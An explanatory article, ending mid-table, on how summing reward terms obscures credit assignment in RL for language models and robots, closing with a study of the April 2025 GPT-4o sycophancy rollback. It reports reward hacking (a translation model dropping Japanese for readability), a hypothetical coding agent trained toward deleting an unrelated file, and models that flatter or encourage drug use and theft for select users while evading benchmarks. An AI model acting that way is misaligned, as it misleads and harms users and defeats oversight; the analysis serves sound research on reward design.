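# Combining several behaviours into one scalar reward, and the credit assignment problem this causes

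## Rewards, reward terms and credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the behaviour of a program, called the agent, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Designers usually want more than one thing. For example, a language model should answer correctly and keep to a required format, and a walking robot should move forward without falling over. The common solution is to score each property separately and add up the scores. Each score is a reward term, and the sum is the combined reward, a single number (a scalar).

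When several reward terms are added together, the training algorithm receives only the total, which does not show which behaviours earned or lost points. Working out which actions were responsible for which reward is the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961, and combining rewards makes it harder. Sometimes this only slows learning. In worse cases, the agent learns the wrong behaviour, or collects the easiest term and neglects the rest.

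### From a score to a change in behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that gives a probability to each available action. A simulated spacecraft's actions are engine firings, and a language model's actions are tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the start state or prompt to the end. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

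Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that matters most for language models, change the policy directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils them down to one expression:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this action more likely. It is multiplied by $\Psi$, which measures how well things went. A positive $\Psi$ moves the parameters in that direction, making the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative $\Psi$ moves them the other way. The reward affects the policy only through $\Psi$.

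The simplest choice for $\Psi$ is the total reward of the rollout, which gives every action in the rollout the same weight, whether or not it was useful. If all rewards are positive, the update tries to raise the probability of every sampled action, and learning depends on small differences between large weights. Subtracting a baseline helps by making below-baseline rewards negative. With a baseline of 6, a rollout that scored 5 counts as −1 and one that scored 7 counts as +1. A baseline that depends only on the situation reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

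A natural baseline is a value function $V(s)$, a learned prediction of the return to expect from state $s$. A related function, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the return after taking action $a$ in that state. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average from the same state. Training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

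### One advantage for a whole response

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for much of the early training of chat models, learns a value function alongside the policy and gives each token its own advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the value function is typically another model of about the policy's size, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute needed for training. It is also hard to train the value function to make accurate predictions at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

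*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, a reward model or checking program scores them, and the average score of the whole group serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The reward of response $i$ is $r_i$, and $t$ is the position of a token in it. The advantage does not depend on $t$, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each token of the two wrong responses gets −1 and each token of the two correct ones gets +1, including those in any false start that the model later corrected.

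Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage does less harm than it may seem to. Filler words appear about as often in good responses as in bad ones, so over many rollouts the updates to them roughly cancel, while tokens that affect the outcome keep a net update. Training also reinforces any habit that happens to accompany success in the sampled rollouts. The updates are noisy, and the noise grows with rollout length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter rollouts. But many rollouts are now long. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on a 2025 mathematics competition, and agents in one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such a rollout fail, each of the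 dozens of sound actions after it gets the same penalty as the call.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a separate model. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the later ones. This gives different parts of a response different credit, but it requires training a model that can judge the steps.

### Why rewards have several terms

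For some tasks a lone success signal is too rare to learn from. A spacecraft that fires its engines at random will hardly ever land softly, so a reward for landing and nothing else would leave a beginner with almost no feedback. Designers add terms that reward partial progress, and others that charge for waste. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard test environment, has this list:

| Reward term | Effect |
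|---|---|
| Distance to the landing pad | rises as the craft gets closer |
| Speed | rises as the craft slows down |
| Tilt | falls as the craft leans over |
| Leg contact | +10 for each leg on the ground |
| Main engine | −0.3 for each frame it fires |
| Side engine | −0.03 for each frame it fires |
| Ending | +100 for a safe landing, −100 for a crash |

An episode counts as a solution at 200 points. According to the development version of Gymnasium's documentation, the ±100 replaces the reward of the final step. The agent gets one number per frame, but the reward doesn't have to be a single number. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* is the same simulation with a vector reward, a list of four numbers, one each for the ending, the progress terms and the fuel penalty of each of the two types of engine.

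MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the combined reward in its general form as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Each $R_i$ is a reward term, and $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives it. The total is a simple weighted sum, although each term can be a complicated function of the situation.

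Rewards for language models follow the same pattern. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained models to call external tools such as search engines, with two main terms:

- **Format**, 0 or 1: the output contains the required markers for reasoning, tool calls and replies, in the right order.
- **Correctness**, −3 to 3: the calls match a reference answer in tool name, parameter names and parameter values.

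The correctness term is itself a sum. A checking program counts matches, divides by the highest possible count, multiplies by 6 and subtracts 3. For a reference answer with one call and two parameters, the highest count is 4, with one point for the tool, one for the parameter names and two for the values. A model that gets everything right except one value has 3 out of 4, so its correctness score is 1.5. With correct format its reward is 2.5, and GRPO receives only this total. The reward has no explicit weights, but the ranges act as weights, since correctness can change the total by six points and format by only one.

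Qian and colleagues found that splitting correctness into finer parts made learning more stable and more effective. A likely reason is partial credit: a nearly correct call scores higher than a badly wrong one, even though the total doesn't identify the faulty part. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) still uses the same reward formulas as Qian and colleagues. *MATCH* (2026) reviews other tool-learning rewards that add a penalty for excessive calls or a signal for tool misuse. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the training of Kimi k1.5, a large general-purpose model, also combined several rewards: automatically checkable rewards, the score of a learned reward model and a weighted term for length.

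The checkers produce separate scores, but the update uses only one multiplier per action, so the scores have to be combined at some point. Adding them straight away is the easiest method, and the weights let designers state their priorities. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes summing everything and then applying GRPO as the usual approach. It also reports that the weights are less reliable than they seem, because a model often optimises a much easier term whatever its weight. Different mixtures of success and failure can add up to the same total, and GRPO's normalisation can erase further differences between them.

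### When, which action and which term

Credit assignment involves several questions that are easy to confuse: when the agent earned a reward, which action led to it, and which reward term it belongs to.

Delayed rewards make it hard to tell when the actions that earned them happened. The lander receives its 100 points on the last frame, well after the braking that made a soft landing possible. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as one of learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. Part of the difficulty is telling lucky outcomes from those caused by good decisions.

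Even with the timing settled, several candidates may remain. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of animal and human learning, describes tasks in which a subject sees several cues together and only one of them matters for the reward. A non-specific reward signal can then strengthen the irrelevant cues as well, simply because they were nearby. Stolyarova calls this structural credit assignment, as opposed to temporal. (Pignatelli and colleagues use "structural" for something else, the credit due to individual parameters of a network.)

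When a reward combines several terms, an agent can't tell from the total how much each term contributed, even if the reward is immediate and only one action could have caused it. Suppose the lander is falling fast and fires its main engine for a single frame. The reward function subtracts 0.3 points for the firing and adds some points for slowing the craft. The agent receives only the net figure, so it can't separate the fuel penalty from the benefit of braking. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives a similar example from everyday praise, in which a cook who hears "great dinner!" has to guess what to repeat, while one who hears "the seasoning was perfect" knows. Delay and long chains of actions also make learning harder when the reward has a single term. Uncertainty about terms arises only when designers add terms together, so it is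 the central credit assignment problem for combined rewards.

Assigning credit also requires knowing which action affected each reward term. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, give the example of a tool call whose arguments are all correct but whose response lacks the required reasoning tag. Keeping the format score separate would show which term was low, but a uniform advantage would still penalise the correct arguments as heavily as the place where the tag should have been. Each verifier (the program or model that checks one property) typically examines only a small part of the response. Full credit assignment would therefore require a grid, with a share of credit for each pairing of an action with a reward term.

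### Two ways of not knowing

The statement that an agent "doesn't know" what earned its score can mean that the training update lacks the information. GRPO receives one number per response, so it can't treat the tokens behind a format failure differently from those behind a wrong argument. The statement can also mean that the agent has no access to the score when it acts. The lander's policy takes in eight numbers (position, velocity, angle, rate of turn and the contact of each leg), and the score isn't among them. A language model in ordinary GRPO training produces its response before anyone scores it. Reward changes the policy by scaling the update, whether or not the agent represents the reward, so a model can learn to write a reasoning tag without representing the format term.

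The other meaning concerns a model that sees its own score, perhaps in its prompt, but can't work out what earned it. A model that sees its score may assign credit better than the training update does. If it knows that its task has a format rule, for example, it can look back, find the missing tag and make a good guess. Conversely, training can raise the probability of the right tokens even if the model would give a wrong explanation of its success.

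Some limits apply to both. Zhang proves that the text so far, the action and the outcome are sometimes not enough to determine even the sign of the credit. In the proof, a hidden coin toss sets the situation, the agent always happens to choose the action that matches the coin, and the reward is always 1. That record fits a world in which action 1 would always have succeeded and action 0 only half the time, but it fits the reverse equally well. Action 1 deserves credit in the first world and blame in the second, so no method that uses only the record can determine which it deserves, however much data it has. Restoring the situation as it was before the choice, including the hidden parts, and trying the other action does work. This is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a live website.

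## An agent scored on three behaviours at once

Suppose a coding agent works on a bug report, and three verifiers score the result. The agent gets +1 for fixing the bug, +1 for a closing message that honestly lists what it did not test, and −1 for deleting a file that has nothing to do with the bug. GRPO trains it on the total. One group of four rollouts comes out like this:

| Rollout | Bug fixed | Honest report | File deleted | Total | Advantage |
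|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean total is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a total of 1 gives an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58. In rollout 1 the delete command gets that advantage too, so the update makes the deletion more likely. The other three rollouts left the file alone, and their advantages add up to −0.58, so on balance this group trains the agent to delete the file.

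The verifiers' separate scores contained the information needed to prevent this. The deletion scores average −0.25, so rollout 1 is 0.75 below average on that term and 0.5 above average on each of the other two. These differences add up to +0.25, which no longer shows the −0.75 on deletion. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves the general result: if the competing rollouts stay the same, GRPO on summed rewards gives the same advantage to every combination of scores with the same total. This holds for continuous scores as well as for zeros and ones.

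### More rollouts usually correct the mistake

The result depends on which rollouts happen to be in the group. A rollout that fixed the bug, reported honestly and deleted nothing would have scored 2, but none of these four did all three. If such a rollout replaced rollout 4, the totals would be 1, 1, 1 and 2. The mean would rise to 1.25, rollout 1 would get −0.58, and the deletion would become less likely.

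With enough varied rollouts, the average update is right. Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the average score on term $i$ for a policy with parameters $\theta$. The average combined reward is the weighted sum of these, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i w_i J_i(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

Computing a separate gradient for each term and then adding the gradients with the same weights would give the same average update. This is only approximately true for GRPO, which divides by each group's own standard deviation and so gives some groups more influence than others. "Right" here means right for the chosen weights. A later section covers the dispute over whether weights can express every trade-off.

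Suppose each of the three behaviours occurs independently in half of all rollouts. Rollouts with a deletion then average 0 points and rollouts without one average 1. Of all possible groups of four rollouts, about 73% make deletion less likely, 6% make it more likely, and the rest have no net effect. The group in the table is one of the 6%. Training would still get rid of the deletions, though some steps would make them more likely.

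### Noise from the other terms

The number of rollouts needed depends on the number of reward terms. Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021) point out in *Factored Policy Gradients* that reward terms which an action cannot influence add variance without helping the agent learn about that action. The size of this effect is easy to derive when the agent chooses each of $n$ behaviours independently and each choice has its own parameter.

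For one rollout, let $z_i$ be the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's choice about behaviour $i$, and let $\tilde r_j$ be the score on term $j$ minus its average. The update for behaviour $i$ is

$$g_i = z_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \tilde r_j$$

Only the part with $j = i$ has an average other than zero. In the other parts, $z_i$ and $\tilde r_j$ are independent and each averages zero, so their product does too. In any single rollout, though, those parts are still there, and their variances add up:

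$$\mathrm{Var}(g_i) = w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i \tilde r_i) + \mathbb{E}[z_i^2] \sum_{j \neq i} w_j^2 \sigma_j^2$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of term $j$. The variance of every other term adds noise to the update for one behaviour. With $n$ terms of equal size, the sum on the right has $n-1$ equal parts. Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so the number of rollouts needed for a given precision grows about linearly with the number of terms.

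If each behaviour occurs half the time and each term is worth one point, the average update has size 1/4 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n-1}/4$. That gives these figures:

| | 2 terms | 10 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one term with the total | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Noise in one rollout's update, relative to the signal | 1 | 3 |
| Rollouts needed to bring the noise down to 10% of the signal | 100 | 900 |

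The coding agent, with three terms, needs 200. If each behaviour's update used only its own term, this example would have no noise, but that is because the rate is 50%. Real terms have some noise of their own.

Policy gradients are not to blame for the linear growth. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any algorithm which learns only from the sum of $n$ local rewards needs a number of trials roughly proportional to $n$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They write about $n$ cooperating agents, but a single agent making $n$ independent choices faces the same problem. Their example is about as simple as a learning problem can be, with one state, one step and two actions per agent, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. The total can take only $n+1$ values. After $m$ trials there are at most $(n+1)^m$ possible records, so the algorithm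 has at most that many possible answers, and for small $m$ these are too few to cover the $2^n$ ways in which the right actions could be arranged. The resulting bound is

$$m \geq \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}$$

For 100,000 traffic lights, this comes to about 2,800 trials. For ten terms, it is less than one trial, so the theorem is not useful for a reward with only a handful of terms, and the variance calculation is more informative there. When the local rewards are available, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that the agents explore well and each one directly affects only a few others.

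All this assumes that the reward terms are of equal size. When their sizes differ, the smaller terms have less influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with GRPO's advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two terms with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.0995, so the smaller term hardly affects the update, even if the designer cares about both equally.

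The experiment used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options. Each option had a hidden value, and each of three reward terms gave that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second term also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it, to make it harder to learn. The third term is nearly equal to the hidden value, but the first term's noise obscures it once the terms are added. Over five random seeds, GRPO on the sum improved the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation before adding led to a better policy sooner.

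The same thing happened in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model trained on the plain sum of the two raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It became more readable by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by writing no Japanese at all. A separate judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% after training with rescaled terms. Rescaling still combines the terms into a single number per rollout, so these experiments provide more evidence about the relative size of the terms than about keeping them separate.

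Spooner and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when the reward terms are kept separate. Their agent had to find 1,000 hidden numbers at once, and a penalty applied to all of its guesses except the last. The reward for the last guess was tiny compared with the total. Under an ordinary policy gradient, that guess stayed noisy. When the agent updated each guess using only the reward terms that guess affected, the noise went away.

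### Behaviours that always occur together

Some credit assignment errors persist however many rollouts are collected. Suppose the coding agent finishes every successful fix with a clean-up command that deletes the unrelated file, so that the fix and the deletion always occur together or not at all. If the fix scores +1 and the deletion −1, they cancel, and training neither encourages the fix nor discourages the deletion. If the designer lowers the penalty to 0.5, the pair adds 0.5 to the reward, and training makes both more common. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of the pair's combined value but can't show how much each part contributes, because the totals would be the same if the fix were worth 0.5 and the deletion nothing.

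A neural policy gives every token at least a small probability, so an agent that "always" runs the clean-up when it fixes a bug does so with a probability slightly below 1. Let $q$ be the share of bug-fixing rollouts in which the agent also runs the clean-up. The average update for that choice and the variance that the other reward terms add to it are both proportional to $q(1-q)$. The number of rollouts needed is therefore proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$, and no number is enough if $q$ is exactly 1. At $q = 0.99$, the agent needs about 25 times as many rollouts as at $q = 0.5$, and at $q = 0.999$ about 250 times as many.

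Keeping the reward terms separate removes the noise from other terms, but it can't supply the missing rollouts in which the agent fixes the bug and skips the clean-up. Those have to come from more varied behaviour, for example from occasionally forcing the agent to leave out the command. If a single indivisible action causes both the fix and the deletion, the two can't be separated, and the net score is the correct score for that action under those weights.

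In the opposite case, the agent can collect the rewards one at a time. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, call rewards independently obtainable if the policy that pursues one does not collect the others. They trained a network to split a reward in this way. In a small grid with a reward in each corner, a network set to produce four terms assigned one to each corner. They also point out that many splits are useless. Dividing a reward into $n$ equal shares, for example, gives a vector with no more information than the original number.

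### A vector names the term, not the action

A vector reward for rollout 1 would be (1, 1, −1). This identifies the low term, but as with the missing reasoning tag earlier, the training algorithm also needs a link from each term to the actions that affect it. If it applies all three scores to every token, the result is the same as using their sum.

*Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2023) uses a matrix to record which actions affect which reward terms. Its simulated household robots have a base, an arm and a head, with 11 action dimensions (separately controllable movements) and eight reward terms, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping the camera on the target. Each row of the matrix stands for an action dimension and each column for a reward term, with a 1 wherever the action affects the term. Each action dimension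 learns from the sum of the advantages marked 1 in its row. If every entry were 1, each dimension would learn from the sum of all eight advantages, as it does when the reward terms are simply added together.

To find the links, the robot first moves at random. A model learns to predict each reward term from the situation and all the actions, and then again with one action dimension hidden. If hiding it makes the prediction clearly worse, the matrix gets a 1 for that action dimension and reward term. This only works if the action dimensions vary independently. Random movement ensures that they do, but a trained agent with fixed habits would not, for the same reason that the clean-up command was a problem above.

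With the discovered matrix, the two robot models succeeded in 93.6% and 92.1% of 1,000 test runs. With PPO on the summed reward, they succeeded in 74.3% and 79.0%. A handwritten matrix that simply separated the arm from the base did about as well as the summed reward.

A simpler test in a grid world shows why the links matter. The agent lost 5 points for leaving certain coloured tiles without making the right arm movement, which it usually got wrong early in training. PPO on the summed reward applied the penalty to the agent's steps as well as its arm movements, so the agent learned to avoid the coloured tiles and couldn't reach the goal. The discovered matrix solved this problem. A random matrix did worse than the plain sum, although it used the same separate reward terms, so separating the rewards can hurt when the links are wrong.

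The links don't have to be perfect. Spooner and colleagues trained a controller for nine traffic lights and let each light learn only from delays on the streets next to it. This ignores any effect on traffic further away, so the updates are slightly biased. The controller still learned faster and performed better in the end than it did with the citywide reward. In a larger network of twelve lights, performance fell steadily as the researchers added reward terms from more distant lights. For a language model, the links would have to connect reward terms to tokens. MRTPO, covered in a later section, is designed to do this.

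### Key-to-Door with factored rewards

Delay makes it harder to link actions to rewards. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that combines delay with several reward terms. An episode lasts 100 steps. To reach a treasure worth 0.01, the agent has to pick up a key on the first step and unlock a door near the end. In between, four distractors that the agent can't influence switch on and off at random, and each adds 0.0025 to the reward for every step it is on. The total they add over an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.025, two and a half times the reward for the treasure.

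The environment returns a vector of eight rewards, one for each component of the state. All seven methods in the comparison learned a separate table of Q-values for each component and chose actions by adding the tables. Six of them are still equivalent to learning from the combined reward, because all eight tables follow the same linear update rule with the same settings, so their sum is exactly the table that a combined-reward learner would have produced.

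The seven methods differ in how they pass a reward back to earlier actions. Five use a fixed setting, ranging from relying almost entirely on the predicted value of the next state to waiting for the actual outcome of the episode. The sixth adjusts the setting at each step, passing a reward further back when the next state is more predictable. This fails when the distractors are present, because with four random switches no particular next state has a probability above about 1/16, and the credit shrinks to almost nothing within a few steps. The seventh makes the same adjustment separately for each component. The key and the treasure are predictable, so credit for the treasure reaches the first step regardless of the distractors.

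The seventh method missed the treasure in 669 of 5,000 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 17 over ten trials. The other six averaged between 1,881 and 2,688 misses. Five of them had standard deviations of around 2,000, which suggests that the agent learned the task in some trials and never learned it in others. Each method used its best learning rate.

The agents had to act at random part of the time, at a rate that fell from 100% to 10% over the first 500 episodes. If the rate fell in a straight line, an agent that knew the best policy from the beginning would still have missed the treasure about 668 times. The method missed it 669 times, so it must have learned the task almost immediately.

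This is strong evidence that separate reward terms can help, but the task was built to favour them. The distractors and the treasure fall into different components, and the whole problem is small enough to fit in a table. The result also shows that storing the terms separately doesn't help if the algorithm then treats them all alike.

### Newer comparisons

More recent experiments with larger systems mostly show the same pattern, with smaller differences. *E³-Orch* (2026) trained language models to coordinate agents, using three rewards. Adding the raw rewards before normalising, instead of normalising each separately, lowered task performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points but kept most of the reduction in token use. Ye and colleagues also got better image captions when they normalised their rewards for correctness, coverage and language quality separately.

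Robotics papers usually compare one value function, or critic, for the combined reward with several critics for separate groups of terms. *TactileStep* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk using each setup, with the same reward terms and the same amount of training. With two critics, the robot's feet landed more softly on all six types of terrain. The landing force fell from 580 to 321 newtons going down stairs, but only from 307 to 278 on flat ground. In *Embrace Collisions* (2025), which taught a humanoid to make movements such as touching the ground with its body, a single critic reached similar performance to several but took much longer. We would expect this from the linearity argument if the main drawback of adding terms is noise.

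Comparisons between agents with one critic and agents with several are easy to get wrong. Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, first found that a humanoid robot with two critics reached for targets 3.5 times as fast as one with a single critic. But the test held both robots' fingers open, although the single-critic robot had trained with control of its fingers. When it could control them again, the gap fell to 1.3 times. The two training runs also differed in their update rule, training schedule and reward weights, among other things, so even the remaining gap may not be due to the critics. Yardımcı calls for a test that changes only the critic.

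## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered its users. The company blamed the balance between its reward terms. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

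The problem was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them even when it is wrong or bad for them. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged a user who felt like "god" and a "prophet". According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How a new reward term can tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it has not published the weights or its exact method for combining the signals.

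The April update changed how training used user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

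A user may click thumbs-up for a correct answer or for a compliment, and the click doesn't record which. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model at Meta on similar clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they point out that a click in a long conversation may not be about the latest response. So the thumbs-up reward already combines several judgements, and the credit assignment problem begins there, before this reward is added to the others.

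Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a behaviour more common. They analyse training that maximises reward but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. If this training is light, the share of flattering responses changes in proportion to the covariance between flattery and reward among the starting model's responses. They treat the reward as a single quantity. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part per reward term:

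$$\Delta P(\text{flattery}) \approx \beta\, p(1-p) \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of training, $p$ is the share of flattering responses at the start, and $w_i$ is the weight of term $i$. The gap $d_i$ is the average score of flattering responses on that term minus the average score of frank ones.

Flattery becomes more common if the weighted gaps add up to more than zero, even if none of the terms refers to flattery. A primary term that favours frank responses keeps the sum negative until a new term with a positive gap outweighs it. The same formula applies to usefulness, with its own gaps. If users reward both useful and flattering responses, a feedback term can make the model more useful and more sycophantic in the same training run.

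### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the update, the reward consists of the primary term alone, on which flattering responses score 0.20 lower than frank ones. Three changes follow:

- **User feedback** gets 15% of the weight, leaving 85% for the primary term. Flattering responses score 0.60 higher on the new term.
- **Memory** lets the model tailor its compliments to the user, which raises that 0.60 to 1.00.
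- **Fresher data** contains more requests for personal advice. The primary term is worse at spotting flattery there, so its gap shrinks from −0.20 to −0.12.

Suppose the model flatters in 20% of its responses before this training, $\beta$ is 10, and, for a given prompt, all flattering responses get one reward and all frank responses get another. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{10d}$, where $d$ is the total reward for a flattering response minus that for a frank one.

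| Changes | Primary term | Feedback term | Total gap | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 | 3% |
| Feedback | −0.170 | +0.090 | −0.080 | 10% |
| Memory | −0.200 | 0 | −0.200 | 3% |
| Fresher data | −0.120 | 0 | −0.120 | 7% |
| Feedback and memory | −0.170 | +0.150 | −0.020 | 17% |
| Feedback and fresher data | −0.102 | +0.090 | −0.012 | 18% |
| Memory and fresher data | −0.120 | 0 | −0.120 | 7% |
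| All three | −0.102 | +0.150 | +0.048 | 29% |

With any one or two of the changes, the reward still favours frank responses and training reduces flattery below 20%. The reward favours flattery only when all three are combined. Memory has no effect by itself here, because the old reward has no term that rewards compliments tailored to the user. The feedback term alone does raise flattery in the finished model from 3% to 10%, but this harm would be missed if nobody measured flattery.

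The feedback term moves the total gap by 0.12. Of this, 0.03 comes from dilution, since the primary term has less weight and so counteracts flattery less. The other 0.09 arises because the new term itself scores flattering responses higher. OpenAI's explanation could cover either effect, but the two effects need different remedies. Restoring the primary term's full weight would undo only the dilution, and even that assumes weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues found that they don't always do so.

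### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so a model could become more sycophantic while its scores stayed good.

The company also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage. These tests were not an independent check, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were now also part of the reward. If users give flattery too many thumbs-up, they distort the training and the test in the same direction.

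Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict heart reactions in Meta's chatbot. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. They recommend using the score to screen releases, but only alongside checks of qualities such as factuality and safety, because the score mainly captures a positive tone.

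*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation by *The New York Times*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that did best in the A/B tests was called HH internally, and users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, and three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. On either account, the company gave the user metrics priority over these concerns.

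A standard sycophancy test might not have caught the problem either. Months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). It learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, yet its scores on two sycophancy benchmarks often hardly changed. An average over all users can also hide severe harm to a few. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else, and its benchmark scores no longer differed from those of the untrained model.

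### What the incident proves

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an ablation, an experiment that retrains the model without one of the changes to measure that change's effect. It also wrote that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

OpenAI's other statements make it harder to tell how new the thumbs signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of how the company teaches its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the OpenAI teams that investigated HH concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not released data that would let outsiders check this.

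The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If OpenAI first added the thumbs term to the reward in April, that term can't have caused the March version's sycophancy.

Eight kinds of training run, one for each row of the invented table, would separate the effects of the three changes. Every run would start from the same model, with several random seeds for each combination of changes, and researchers would count sycophantic responses to a fixed set of prompts. To test dilution alone, they could replace the thumbs scores with random numbers of the same spread and weight, which would dilute the primary term without rewarding flattery. If the model still became sycophantic, dilution would be enough to explain it. Testing the immediate effect of memory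 is easier, since it only requires running the finished model with memory on and off.

### Experiments on user feedback and memory

The closest published experiment is the one at Meta. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They gave the heart-reaction term a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3:

| Weight on heart reactions | Change in live heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
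|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
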